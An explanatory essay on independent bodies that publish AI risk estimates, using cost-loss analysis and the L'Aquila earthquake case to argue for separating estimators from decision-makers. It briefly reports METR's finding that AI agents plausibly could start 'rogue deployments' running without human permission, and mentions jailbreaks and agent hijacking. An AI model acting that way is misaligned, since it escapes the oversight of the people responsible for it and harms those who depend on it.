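# The design of independent bodies that publish AI risk estimates

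## Risk estimates, thresholds and decisions

An AI risk estimate is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that AI systems will cause a defined type and size of harm within a defined period. An invented example is "a 2% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack does more than $1 billion of damage in the next twelve months". An estimating body is an organisation that produces and publishes such estimates and revises them as the evidence changes, as a weather service does with the chance of rain.

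Such a body would have two main users, regulators and deployers. Regulators can restrict an AI system, for instance by ordering its developer (the company that trained it) to withdraw it or add protections. Deployers are organisations that use AI systems in their own work or services, such as a bank that lets an AI agent handle payments. They have to decide whether to use a system and with what precautions.

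The definition includes a harm, a size and a date because without them nobody can check the number afterwards. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, credits the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock with the point that a forecast needs an objective measure and a deadline. The computer scientist Stephen Casper gives an example of such a measure in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He and his co-authors count an AI-enabled terrorism incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, figures they took from the definitions in certain AI laws. With a period and a probability added, this would be a risk estimate.

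### What exists now

As of early October 2026, no organisation appears to publish regularly updated probabilities of AI harm in a form that both regulators and deployers could act on. The nearest thing is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced in September. The institute puts its questions to four leading language models and takes the median of their answers. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The institute repeats the questions every week, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

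These are proper risk estimates, and they vary with time. But they concern the whole world, so a bank learns nothing from them about its payment agent, and a regulator learns little about any particular model. The forecasters are also products of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems the forecasts concern.

A second weekly source is Sentinel, a team of forecasters that searches the news for early signs of catastrophe. In April 2026, the team estimated a 14% chance (range 5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or cyber campaign would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year (Sempere, 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*). The estimate covers any such attack, whether or not it involves AI.

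Most of what remains lacks either the probability or the schedule:

- Expert surveys produce probabilities, but once. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them a chance above 10% of a catastrophic outcome.
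- METR, a group that tests AI models, does intend to repeat its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents in use inside four developers, and its summary gives the main finding in words: the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.
- Concordia AI scores models from 15 developers on a set of risk indices, which *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives grades to AI companies.
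- The International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts, gathers the scientific evidence for governments. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry's *Second key update* notes.

Other risk estimates are personal guesses at p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who recently put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This estimate specifies an event and a deadline, but it has no published method that another person could repeat. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

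The published figures are also hard to compare. In the expert survey, 18 separate risks were each given a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while the AIRO figure for the total risk by 2030 is 0.47%. These estimates may not contradict each other, because they define catastrophe differently. The survey's threshold was one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harms, while AIRO's is the death of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people. The published numbers don't show how much of the gap comes from these definitions and how much from real disagreement. A body that used one fixed list of harms would at least remove the differences in definition.

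In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The methods for modeling AI risk are still being developed. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list questions that the field has yet to answer.

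### Measurement, estimate, threshold, response

It helps to keep four things apart that discussions of AI risk often run together.

A capability measurement records what a system can do. For example, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute says that models now complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. These percentages are shares of tasks, not chances of harm. Estimating the chance of harm takes further evidence on who would misuse the skill, what stands in their way and how much damage would follow. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), warns that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The same caution applies to indices. Concordia AI's highest index for cyber offence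 rose 31% in a year, but this does not show whether a serious attack became 3% or 300% more likely.

A risk estimate is the probability itself, such as AIRO's 0.47% by 2030.

An action threshold is the probability above which a particular decision-maker considers a given measure worth taking. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally trigger mandatory mitigation. This 10% threshold is a choice rather than a finding about AI, and other people could reasonably choose 1%.

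A response is the action the decision-maker then takes. In September 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette, OpenAI announced that it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns. Sentinel noted a smaller response in August, when a Chinese company cited cyber risks as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights (the files needed to run the model independently).

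### Why the estimate moves

New models are the obvious reason. AIRO tests how much they matter by having each of its four forecasting models predict the top score that any AI will reach on a general capability index in March 2027. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming that progress runs ahead of that prediction, at the 75th percentile. The forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. METR likewise expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months of its assessment.

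Safeguards, by contrast, lower risk estimates. When the 272 experts assumed reasonable, cost-effective mitigations, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. Casper points out that a developer that controls all access to a model can combine filters, monitoring and other protections, and add more later, while a model whose weights are public is hard to safeguard. Releasing a model's weights can therefore change the risk in a day.

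A risk estimate made at a model's release goes out of date even if the developer never changes the model, because users can put it to riskier uses and attackers can find new ways around its safeguards. A model that fails while summarising meeting notes does limited damage, but the same model can do much more if it has authority to move money. Attackers also look for new "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Concordia AI's platform scores defences against 31 known jailbreak methods, and only 40% of models scored above 80. When someone finds a new method, it will lower the protection even of models that passed every earlier test.

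### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose a protective measure costs C, and suppose it prevents a loss L that will otherwise occur with probability p. A decision-maker who takes the measure pays C for certain. One who does not take it pays nothing most of the time and L occasionally, which averages out at p × L. The measure pays when C is smaller than p × L, or in other words when

p > C / L.

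This is the cost-loss rule, and C/L is the action threshold. Meteorologists have used it since the 1950s. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, uses it to compare how valuable forecasts are to users who act on a small chance of a severe event and to users who wait until they are confident. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a forecast with a 10% chance of rain. Users whose ratio of cost to loss is below 10% take action and the others do not, and both groups are right.

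The rule in this form rests on some assumptions, and for AI none of them is safe.

The threshold C / L assumes that the measure prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction e, the threshold becomes C / (e × L), so the probability needed to justify a measure that prevents half the loss is twice as high.

The rule assumes that the decision-maker is neutral about risk, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $2 million the same as a certain loss of $20,000. A small firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $2 million should act at a lower probability than the rule suggests.

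Finally, it assumes that the probability is reliable, meaning that events the body gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) makes the simple comparison conditional on a "perfectly calibrated" forecast and does not apply the threshold directly to its own forecast. No AI risk forecast has been shown to be nearly that reliable.

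Woo (2017), in *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, offers one way to make decisions with an uncertain estimate. He computes the ratio R = P × L / C, which exceeds 1 exactly when the cost-loss rule favours action, and then asks how confident anyone can be that R exceeds 1 when P and L/C may each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. His illustrative table gives 60% confidence for an R between 1 and 2, 70% between 2 and 5, 80% between 5 and 10, and 90% above 10. He leaves it to the civil protection staff who must act to decide how much confidence to require. Woo also stresses that there are usually options between full action and none. Evacuating a region requires an implausibly high probability, while a safety drill requires only a very low one. A deployer of an AI agent therefore has a different threshold for each measure it might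 take, such as a low one for extra monitoring and a much higher one for switching the agent off.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Each week, an estimating body publishes the probability that an attacker will hijack a certain widely used AI agent at any given deployer within the next seven days. The figure has been 0.01% for months. Then somebody posts a new attack method, and the body raises the figure to 1%.

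Two deployers use the agent, and a hijacking would cost either of them $2,000,000. Either can prevent it by switching the agent off for the week. Deployer A has staff who can take over the work, so doing so would cost it $10,000. Deployer B has rebuilt its business around the agent and would lose $100,000.

Each operator's threshold is the cost of switching off divided by the $2,000,000 loss it would avoid. Switching off costs A $10,000 and B $100,000, so their thresholds are 0.5% and 5%. At a risk of 0.01%, the expected loss is $200 and neither has reason to act. At 1%, the expected loss is $20,000. A switches off and is $10,000 better off on average, while B keeps running because switching off would cost more than the expected loss.

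Now let the body publish only "safe" or "unsafe", and let both deployers do as the label suggests. The expected costs for that week are:

| What the body publishes | Deployer A | Deployer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1%" (A acts, B does not) | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| "Unsafe" (both act) | $10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| "Safe" (neither acts) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

When the probability is 1%, an "unsafe" label costs B $80,000 more than necessary, and a "safe" label costs A $10,000 more than necessary. Moving the body's cut-off does not help, because at any probability between 0.5% and 5%, either label is wrong for one of the two deployers. B also cannot solve the problem by ignoring the "unsafe" label. When the probability is 8%, B's expected loss is $160,000 and it should switch off, but the label is the same as at 1%.

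A regulator could use the same 1% estimate and reach a different decision from B's. Suppose a hijacking at B would also cost B's customers $18,000,000 that B never has to repay. A regulator who counts everyone's losses has an L of $20,000,000 and a threshold of 0.5%. The estimate exceeds that threshold, so the regulator has grounds to order the switch-off, even though B is sensible to decline it when counting only its own losses. Woo describes a similar case in industry, where the authorities may require a petrochemical plant to cut its stocks of hazardous material during a seismic crisis because the danger extends beyond the plant's fence.

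Weather forecasting provides some evidence that probabilities serve more users than a single yes-or-no forecast. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared the two for extreme events one day ahead. For warm extremes, the single forecast had value only for users with a cost-loss ratio between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the probabilistic forecast had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. Much of the gain goes to users with low thresholds, who care about unlikely disasters. However, the paper compared two forecasting systems, not two ways of publishing one forecast. Weather forecasters can also check their work every day, whereas an AI body would have far fewer events to learn from.

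A's calculation may not be reliable. Its R at 1% is exactly 2, for which Woo's table gives 70% confidence that acting is worth the cost. If hijackings occur in only 0.2% of the weeks that the body labels 1%, A is paying $10,000 to avoid an expected loss of $4,000.

### The basic case for separation

The example assumed that the body publishes the number it believes. The case for keeping the estimator apart from the decision-maker starts there:

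1. Users of an estimate have different costs and losses, so one probability can justify a measure for some of them and not for others.
2. An estimator who also answers for the response has a reason to shade the number towards whichever response is easier to defend.
3. A shaded number misleads every other user, because each of them compares it with a threshold of their own and cannot see the shading.
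4. So the body that publishes the estimate should not also choose the response or answer for it.

The first premise follows almost arithmetically once C and L differ. The third follows from how people use the number, and the example shows how much deployers can lose because of a regulator's concerns that they had no part in. If the body is also the regulator, believes the risk is 1%, and wants to avoid a fight with the industry over a switch-off order, it might publish 0.4%. A, with its threshold of 0.5%, would then leave the agent running and be $10,000 worse off on average. If the regulator instead fears blame for a missed attack more than it fears the industry, it might publish 6%. B would then shut down unnecessarily and be $80,000 worse off on average.

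The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is a claim about how people and institutions behave. Only cases can show how strong the pull is and which way it usually runs. Earthquake scientists have already drawn the conclusion. In *The Value, Protocols, and Scientific Ethics of Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan (2013) holds that forecasts have no value in themselves and acquire it only through users' decisions. He cites an international commission's recommendation to separate the scientists who estimate the hazard (the chance of the earthquake itself) from the authorities and individuals who decide what to do. Food regulators have tried a similar separation, despite the objection that estimates themselves contain value choices.

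The four steps do not specify who pays the estimator. A body that makes no decisions can still have a reason to bias its estimates if a developer funds it or controls which models and records it may examine.

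## The L'Aquila earthquake and the rules for operational forecasting

On 6 April 2009 an earthquake struck L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, six days after officials had held a meeting there to calm the population. After the disaster, an international commission recommended separating scientists from civil authorities.

### From the first tremors to the earthquake

Thomas Jordan, the seismologist who chaired the commission, described the events in a 2012 address, *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013). Small earthquakes became more frequent around the city in January 2009, and the authorities evacuated schools. Seismologists call a series of earthquakes a swarm when none is clearly larger than the rest. Jordan and Jones point out in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2010) that most Italian swarms die away and only a few turn out to be foreshocks, the smaller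 earthquakes that come before a large one. Nobody can tell which kind is under way until it is over. Italy's official hazard map had shown since 2004 that the region was dangerous even without a swarm.

In February Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, began to predict larger earthquakes. He relied on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, from detectors he had designed himself. He had no official standing, but the media reported his predictions widely and some people left their towns. At least two of the predictions were false alarms. The commission later interviewed him, and its full report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the April earthquake.

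Government scientists answered Giuliani that nobody had a validated method for predicting earthquakes, that swarms were common in the area, and that the probability of a larger earthquake remained small. All of this was true, but residents could not learn from it whether the probability had gone up.

On 30 March a magnitude-4.1 shock hit the area. The next day Italy's Department of Civil Protection, the national disaster agency, took the unusual step of convening its scientific advisers, the Major Risk Commission, in L'Aquila. Before the meeting, a wiretap recorded the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, telling a local official that he was bringing the experts together because "we want to reassure the public", not because he was worried. He called it "more of a media operation". He also said the experts would say that a hundred magnitude-4 tremors were better than silence, because they released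 energy and so prevented a damaging earthquake.

The energy theory is wrong. A magnitude-6.3 earthquake releases nearly 3,000 times as much energy as a magnitude-4 one, so a hundred small shocks relieve very little of the strain. They also make a large earthquake more likely in the short term, since one earthquake can trigger others. The theory had reached the public before the experts met. At a press conference, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said, "The scientific community tells us there is no danger", and gave the continuing discharge of energy as the reason. De Bernardinis was neither a seismologist nor a member of the Major Risk Commission.

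At a short meeting, the experts found no reason to consider a sequence of small shocks a sure predictor of a strong one. Jordan thinks this conclusion was correct but says few seismologists would call it complete.

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude-3.9 shock hit the city. People in this part of Italy customarily spend the night outdoors after such a shock, and Vincenzo Vittorini discussed doing so with his wife and nine-year-old daughter. He remembered the official statements that each shock made a large one less likely, and he persuaded them to stay inside. The main earthquake came at 3:32 a.m. Their apartment building collapsed, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people. The earthquake killed 309 people in all, injured more than 1,500 and drove more than 65,000 from their homes.

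### The trial

In June 2010 prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists associated with the Major Risk Commission with manslaughter. In court documents, they called the experts' risk assessment "generic and ineffective" and held that the defendants had given the public incomplete and contradictory information. The judge who sent the case to trial agreed that the defendants' public statements had undermined efforts to protect people. Scientific societies around the world protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do, but that was not the accusation in the court documents.

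On 22 October 2012 the court in L'Aquila convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced the sentence of De Bernardinis, the official who had told the press there was no danger, to two years. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the acquittals and the reduced sentence a year later.

Jordan had argued before the verdict that the prosecution had no merit and that misstatements by non-scientists could hardly make individual scientists criminals. The appeal rulings largely supported his position on the scientists. But they decided only whether the scientists were criminally guilty, not whether they had let a decision-maker speak for them.

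### Where the estimate and the decision mixed

Bertolaso had decided to reassure the public and chosen an estimate to support this before the experts assessed anything. De Bernardinis then presented that estimate as the experts' view, although they had not yet met.

In Jordan's account, the experts also made a mistake. Giuliani's predictions had narrowed the public discussion to whether a larger earthquake would hit the city, and officials and scientists tried to answer that question even though they could not do so conclusively. They could have told residents that the hazard had risen and which precautions made sense. Instead, they made soothing statements that many residents took for an "anti-alarm", a categorical assurance that no large earthquake would occur.

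Residents had the easiest protective measure available, which was to spend the night outdoors. They would lose only some sleep and warmth, so going outside can be worthwhile even when the probability of an earthquake is very low. Residents had to make this choice without an estimate of that probability. Vittorini's family would have done better if the authorities had said nothing, because no official statement would have weighed against the local custom of going outside.

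Part of the basic case for separation is the claim that an estimator who is also responsible for the response will distort the estimate. The wiretap bears directly on this claim because it shows that the head of the responsible agency wanted a low estimate to keep the public calm. This is unusually good evidence of motive, but it comes from one agency in one week. It also does not establish that the scientists knew of his plan or softened their conclusion because of it.

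### A hundredfold rise to less than 1%

Nobody published a probability of a large earthquake at L'Aquila beforehand, and Italy had no procedure for doing so. Seismologists have since calculated the probabilities their models would have given.

The usual model is ETAS (Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence), which treats every earthquake as able to trigger others, which can trigger more. Its parameters come from three regularities in earthquake records. Larger earthquakes trigger many more aftershocks than smaller ones. The rate of triggering falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the earthquake. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Occasionally a triggered earthquake is larger than the one that triggered it, so the model can also estimate the chance that a small shock will turn out to be a foreshock.

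Seismologists express the effect of recent activity as a probability gain:

G = P(now) / P(long-term average).

Jordan and colleagues report an ETAS gain of 5 to 25 for the day before the L'Aquila earthquake, over an area of about 3,600 square kilometres. The gain was about 100 within the roughly 100 square kilometres where the foreshocks clustered, but even there the chance of a large earthquake within one day stayed far below 1%.

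A second method uses records of how often foreshocks have preceded large earthquakes. For L'Aquila, it gives about a 0.8% chance of a large earthquake within three days, eight to ten times the roughly 0.1% from the commission's preferred ETAS model. Two respectable methods differ this much even with hindsight and good instruments, though the commission considered the difference only marginally significant given how uncertain both models are.

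Jordan compares the two possible errors in the same situation. An alarm would have been false with probability 1 − p, and silence would have missed an earthquake with probability p. He puts the first probability at more than 100 times the second. At p = 0.8%, the ratio is 99.2 to 0.8, or 124 to 1. If the authorities evacuated L'Aquila whenever the three-day chance reached 0.8%, and the estimate were reliable, about 124 of every 125 evacuations would end with no large earthquake.

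If the authorities had to choose between yes and no, "no" was the better answer because it would be right more than 99 times in 100. But they could have given the same answer in any quiet week, when the chance was perhaps a hundred times lower, so it wouldn't help a hospital manager decide whether to test the emergency generators. "Yes" would overstate the danger, since it suggests that people should leave their homes.

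Moving the cut-off for an alarm does not solve this problem, because one of the two error rates is always high when the probability of a large earthquake is low at all times. With a high cut-off, the authorities almost never raise an alarm and miss nearly every earthquake, while with a low one, nearly all their alarms are false. Jordan and colleagues conclude that a yes-or-no prediction always contains less information than the probability it is based on.

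Foreshocks are also an unreliable basis for raising alarms. Of the 26 major earthquakes in Italy over about 60 years, only six followed a moderate shock nearby within the previous three days, so an authority that acted only on such shocks would have missed 20. It would also have raised many false alarms, because fewer than 10% of earthquakes worldwide are followed by a larger one within three days and ten kilometres, according to Jordan and Jones.

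### A similar swarm in California

California also had an earthquake swarm two weeks before the L'Aquila disaster, with more than 50 small earthquakes near Bombay Beach, at the southern end of the San Andreas fault. The largest reached magnitude 4.8 on 24 March 2009. That stretch of the fault last ruptured around 1680. Its long-term chance of a magnitude-7 earthquake is about 24% over 30 years, or 0.0025% per day and 0.01% over four days.

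A standing council of experts met by telephone three and a half hours after the largest shock. It told the state's emergency agency that the swarm might have raised the probability of a major earthquake over the next several days to between 1% and 5%, and that this probability would fall quickly. The gain was therefore 100 to 500, at least as large as the one at L'Aquila. No major earthquake followed.

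The division of labour was clearer than in Italy. According to Snopes (2016), the usual procedure is for the council to write a statement that includes a probability. The state emergency office then sends local authorities the council's assessment along with its own recommendations. A fire chief who receives the message can tell the estimate from the advice, and can disagree with the advice.

However, the statement took a full day to reach the field offices in southern California, and the danger it concerned would fade within days. Jordan, who sat on the council, admitted that its procedures did not meet the standards his commission later set.

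### The seven requirements

The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection, made up of ten scientists from nine countries, published its advice in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009) within six months of the earthquake and its full report in 2011. The commission used "operational forecasting" to mean continually updating authoritative information about future earthquakes and officially releasing it to the public. Jordan's address condenses the advice into seven requirements.

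1. The public should have open access to short-term probabilities from an authoritative, scientific source. If scientists publish nothing, someone like Giuliani will fill the gap. Jordan and Jones describe a rumour that often follows large earthquakes in southern California, in which seismologists know that another is coming and keep quiet to prevent panic. Denials only strengthen it, because the rumour includes the claim that seismologists will deny it. The best defence is a forecast that anyone could already look up.

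2. The source should publish at regular intervals, in calm periods as well as in crises. People who have watched a number for months know what is normal and can make sense of a jump. The commission also warned agencies against introducing a new type of information in the middle of a crisis. A fixed schedule has another advantage, which L'Aquila illustrates: officials can no longer choose the moment at which scientists speak.

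3. Advisories should come from regularly updated forecasting systems that have passed a formal qualification, with rigorous review by experts in producing, delivering and using forecasts. The alternative is improvisation. California's council had mostly used generic probabilities or informal calculations, and it had to schedule a call before it could say anything. Since respectable models can differ tenfold, people who pick a model during a crisis can also pick the answer they want.

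4. Independent testers should check every model for reliability and skill, first against past earthquakes and then continuously against new ones. A model can fit the past simply because its builder adjusted it until it did.

5. Alert procedures should be standard across levels of government. California issued a formal public advisory after a magnitude-4.1 shock near Bombay Beach in 2001 but none after the magnitude-4.8 shock in 2009, which was stronger and closer to the fault.

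6. Authorities should set probability thresholds for their actions in advance, from an analysis of costs and benefits. Short-term estimates are so uncertain that an official without a threshold can justify almost any response, and will face blame for it afterwards either way. The analysis should also count less tangible benefits, such as a public that is mentally prepared.

7. Public statements should follow what social scientists have learned about communication, for example that messages need to be consistent. Most people, reporters included, have little experience with probabilities, and they easily misread a small one.

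The sixth requirement had a precedent in California. Since 1991 the state had sorted warnings about the southern San Andreas fault into four levels, according to the chance of a major earthquake within three days: D for 0.1–1%, C for 1–5%, B for 5–25% and A for anything higher. After a magnitude-7.3 earthquake in 1992, officials added a plan they informally called the "go-to-war scenario". If a magnitude-6 shock occurred within three kilometres of certain stretches of the fault, federal scientists would notify the state within 20 minutes, and the state would act as if there were a one-in-four chance of a major earthquake. The governor recorded a video message in advance, and the state made plans to deploy the National Guard. The plan stayed in force for five years and was never used.

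Fixed levels did not guarantee that anyone would act. In 2004 a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Parkfield raised the chance of a great earthquake to about 10%, which is level B. The council did not meet, and the state emergency office took no direct action.

Cost-benefit analysis is also harder than the cost-loss rule suggests. Someone has to put a value on human lives and medieval buildings. An agency that raises several false alarms loses credibility, and that loss does not appear in any budget. Jordan and colleagues acknowledged that there was still no formal method for converting earthquake probabilities into protective actions.

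### How to test a forecast of something rare

The commission asked for both reliability and skill. A method is reliable if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and it has skill if it does better than a standard reference forecast, such as the long-term average.

A prediction can be almost certain to come true and still show no skill. Jordan and colleagues give the example of predicting an earthquake above magnitude 4 somewhere in Italy within the next year. Anyone with the Italian earthquake records could make that prediction. Forecasters can also inflate their apparent skill by choosing a weak reference model for comparison. If the reference assumes that earthquakes occur at random in space and time, almost any model will beat it, because earthquakes are known to cluster.

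A retrospective test scores a model against earthquakes that have already happened. It is quick and can eliminate bad models, but it cannot establish that a model is good. A prospective test scores forecasts made before the earthquakes happen, and several confidently held ideas about earthquakes have failed such tests. Magnitude-6 earthquakes ruptured the San Andreas fault near Parkfield six times from 1857 to 1966, at intervals that averaged 22 years. In the 1980s the US Geological Survey therefore stated, with 95% confidence, that the next would occur before January 1993, but it did not occur until 2004. In similar experiments in Japan and Turkey, the expected earthquake also did not occur within the predicted window.

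The search for warning signs such as radon shows why the people who propose a prediction method should not also test it. By 1994 an international panel had reviewed 40 proposed precursors. It rejected 31, was undecided on four and placed five on a preliminary list. None of the five has become a working method of prediction. Researchers tend to publish the cases where a signal came before an earthquake and leave out those where it did not, so readers cannot work out how often the signal fails. Researchers also keep adjusting their models, which leaves no fixed forecast to score.

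An international partnership, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, exists to prevent this. It fixes the region, data source and scoring rules before an experiment starts. Researchers submit their models, preferably as computer code, and cannot then alter them or take part in the scoring. Anyone can rerun the experiment and should get the same result. Tests for Italy began on 1 August 2009, with more than 30 models entered. A university in Zürich hosts the European testing centre, which gives the scoring some independence from the forecasters. The earthquake catalogue comes from Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology, which also makes its own forecasts.

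Testing also requires enough earthquakes to compare with the forecasts. The long-term forecast for Italy gives about a 15% chance of a magnitude-6 earthquake somewhere in the country each year, or roughly one every six years. At that rate a tester would wait decades to learn much about forecasts of large earthquakes. But magnitude-4 earthquakes are about a hundred times more common, and an ETAS model forecasts both sizes with the same equations, so testers can score it mainly on the small ones. The model's reputation is based on this kind of testing. The institute began issuing 24-hour aftershock forecasts on the morning after the L'Aquila earthquake, and later tests found that they had followed the sequence reliably and with significant skill. The evidence for large earthquakes is indirect, since it depends on the assumption that they follow the same statistics as small ones.

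### An independent panel that reports to the decision-maker

The 2011 report recommends probabilities partly because a probabilistic forecast "appropriately separates hazard estimation by scientists from the public protection role of civil authorities". Scientists can give a number without recommending anything, and the authorities can decide whether to act without disputing the number.

The commission recommended that an independent panel of experts evaluate forecasting methods and interpret their output, and that the panel report directly to the head of the Department of Civil Protection, who in 2009 was Bertolaso. The panel's formal position would be much the same as that of the Major Risk Commission, which had also advised the department and whose meeting of 31 March the department had called.

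One reason for such a short reporting line is that the probability can change within hours during a swarm, and advice that has to pass through several offices may arrive too late, as it did in California. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection also noted that expert panels reported directly to the heads of agencies in most of the six earthquake-prone countries it surveyed. This shows that the arrangement is common, but not that it protects the experts from pressure.

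Under three-year agreements, the department also defined and paid for the monitoring and hazard evaluation that the National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology carried out. The commission wanted the department to keep the public informed using probabilistic forecasts, which would make it the publisher of the forecasts as well as their main user. The public would hear only about models that the department had approved for operational use. Someone who wanted a lower number could therefore apply pressure through funding, model approval or publication, without changing any calculation.

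Bertolaso had also appointed the commission. Its mandate covered the state of forecasting science and the use of warning signs in civil protection, but not his department's conduct. In their account of the weeks before the earthquake, Jordan and colleagues quote the Major Risk Commission's conclusion but leave out De Bernardinis's statement that there was no danger.

In this design, the estimate is protected mostly by openness. If models run on a schedule, anyone can read the output, and outsiders score it, then an official who announces "no danger" contradicts a number that is already public. The panel matters most when judgement is needed, for instance when two models disagree tenfold or an amateur's prediction needs an answer. In these cases, the head of the department could also do the most harm by privately influencing the panel. The commission did not ask for a rule that the panel publish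 its interpretation at the same moment as it sends it to the department, but such a rule would remove much of this risk with little delay.

Greece shows what can happen without publication. Since 1992 the same Greek government committee has evaluated earthquake predictions and recommended countermeasures. A minister appoints its members, one of whom represents the civil protection service. The committee has never favoured announcing a prediction to the public. In January 2008 it reviewed a published prediction of an earthquake of around magnitude 7 near the Ionian islands and judged it of no practical use. The prediction had reached the public by other routes and worried the islanders for a long time, but no strong earthquake came. Even so, Gerassimos Papadopoulos, the Greek member of the commission, considers the committee's work scientifically and socially useful.

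### Whether the forecasts help

Some seismologists think operational forecasting is a mistake. After L'Aquila, critics called it ineffective, distracting and dangerous, according to Los Alamos Daily Post's *NIST*. Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada, the best-known sceptic, argued with his colleague Rogers in 2014 that people can carry out only a few protective measures within a day, so a daily forecast can have little effect. He told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that such forecasts describe a rise from "practically impossible" to "extremely unlikely".

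Jordan, Marzocchi and two other forecasters replied in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness* (2014). They argued that earthquake probabilities rise and fall over days to years, and that people and organisations are always making decisions about earthquakes, on timescales from days to decades. Forecasters, they said, should give them full information, including the probability of strong shaking at a given place, and should combine short-term forecasts with long-term ones. The four worked on such systems themselves, and belonged to an earthquake research centre in California and to the Italian, American and New Zealand institutes that work on forecasting. An announcement by the Seismological Society of America, *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (2014), presented their reply alongside a paper on how Italy's forecasting system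 was set up.

Despite their tone, the two sides agree on several points, including that the probabilities are low. The commission considered strict building codes and the strengthening of old buildings the most effective protection, and it conceded that nobody had convincingly shown what short-term forecasts add. Jordan and Jones support the case for stronger buildings with the example of Haiti. The earthquake there in January 2010 destroyed buildings that nobody had designed to withstand strong shaking, and because it had no known foreshocks, even a perfect system for tracking swarms would have given no warning.

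Much of the disagreement is about whether enough useful measures are cheap enough to be worth taking. Because the daily chance almost never exceeds 1%, the cost-loss rule favours only measures that cost less than a hundredth of the loss they would prevent. Evacuating a city fails this test, as Wang would expect. Putting emergency crews on alert or spending a night away from an old stone building may pass. Nobody, in Italy or elsewhere, has systematically listed the measures that pass, so neither side can show how many there are.

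A fair test would also have to account for what people would do without the forecast. The commission warned that a large probability gain may overstate how much users learn from a forecast, because they have other sources of information. The residents of L'Aquila had felt three months of tremors, and many had a habit of going outdoors after a strong one. An official forecast might have done little more for them than confirm the habit. This somewhat weakens the case for forecasts, but it makes false reassurance look worse, because it can lead people to abandon a precaution they already take.

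Jordan and Jones also claim that regular official statements would give people a greater sense of order and control. They infer this from studies of post-traumatic stress, which found worse symptoms where the trauma was unpredictable, not from a trial of earthquake forecasts. The charge that forecasts distract from building safety also lacks direct evidence. Testing it would require comparing what communities spend on safer buildings with and without forecasts.

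### Practice in Italy, New Zealand and the United States

Fifteen years after the L'Aquila earthquake, Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues reviewed the operational forecasting systems in use and questioned 20 forecasting experts from around the world. Few countries have such a system, and their review, *Developing, testing, and communicating earthquake forecasts* (2024), describes three.

Italy now produces forecasts every week, regardless of seismic activity, in line with the commission's second requirement. Its interface maps the current weekly probability of a magnitude-4 earthquake, and users can select an area to see how its probability has changed. New Zealand and the United States instead issue forecasts for particular earthquake sequences. The models in all three countries rest on similar principles, Leila Mizrahi told Eos, but each country tested its models differently. The countries also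 present their results differently, using formats that include interactive maps, tables, written scenarios and summary sheets.

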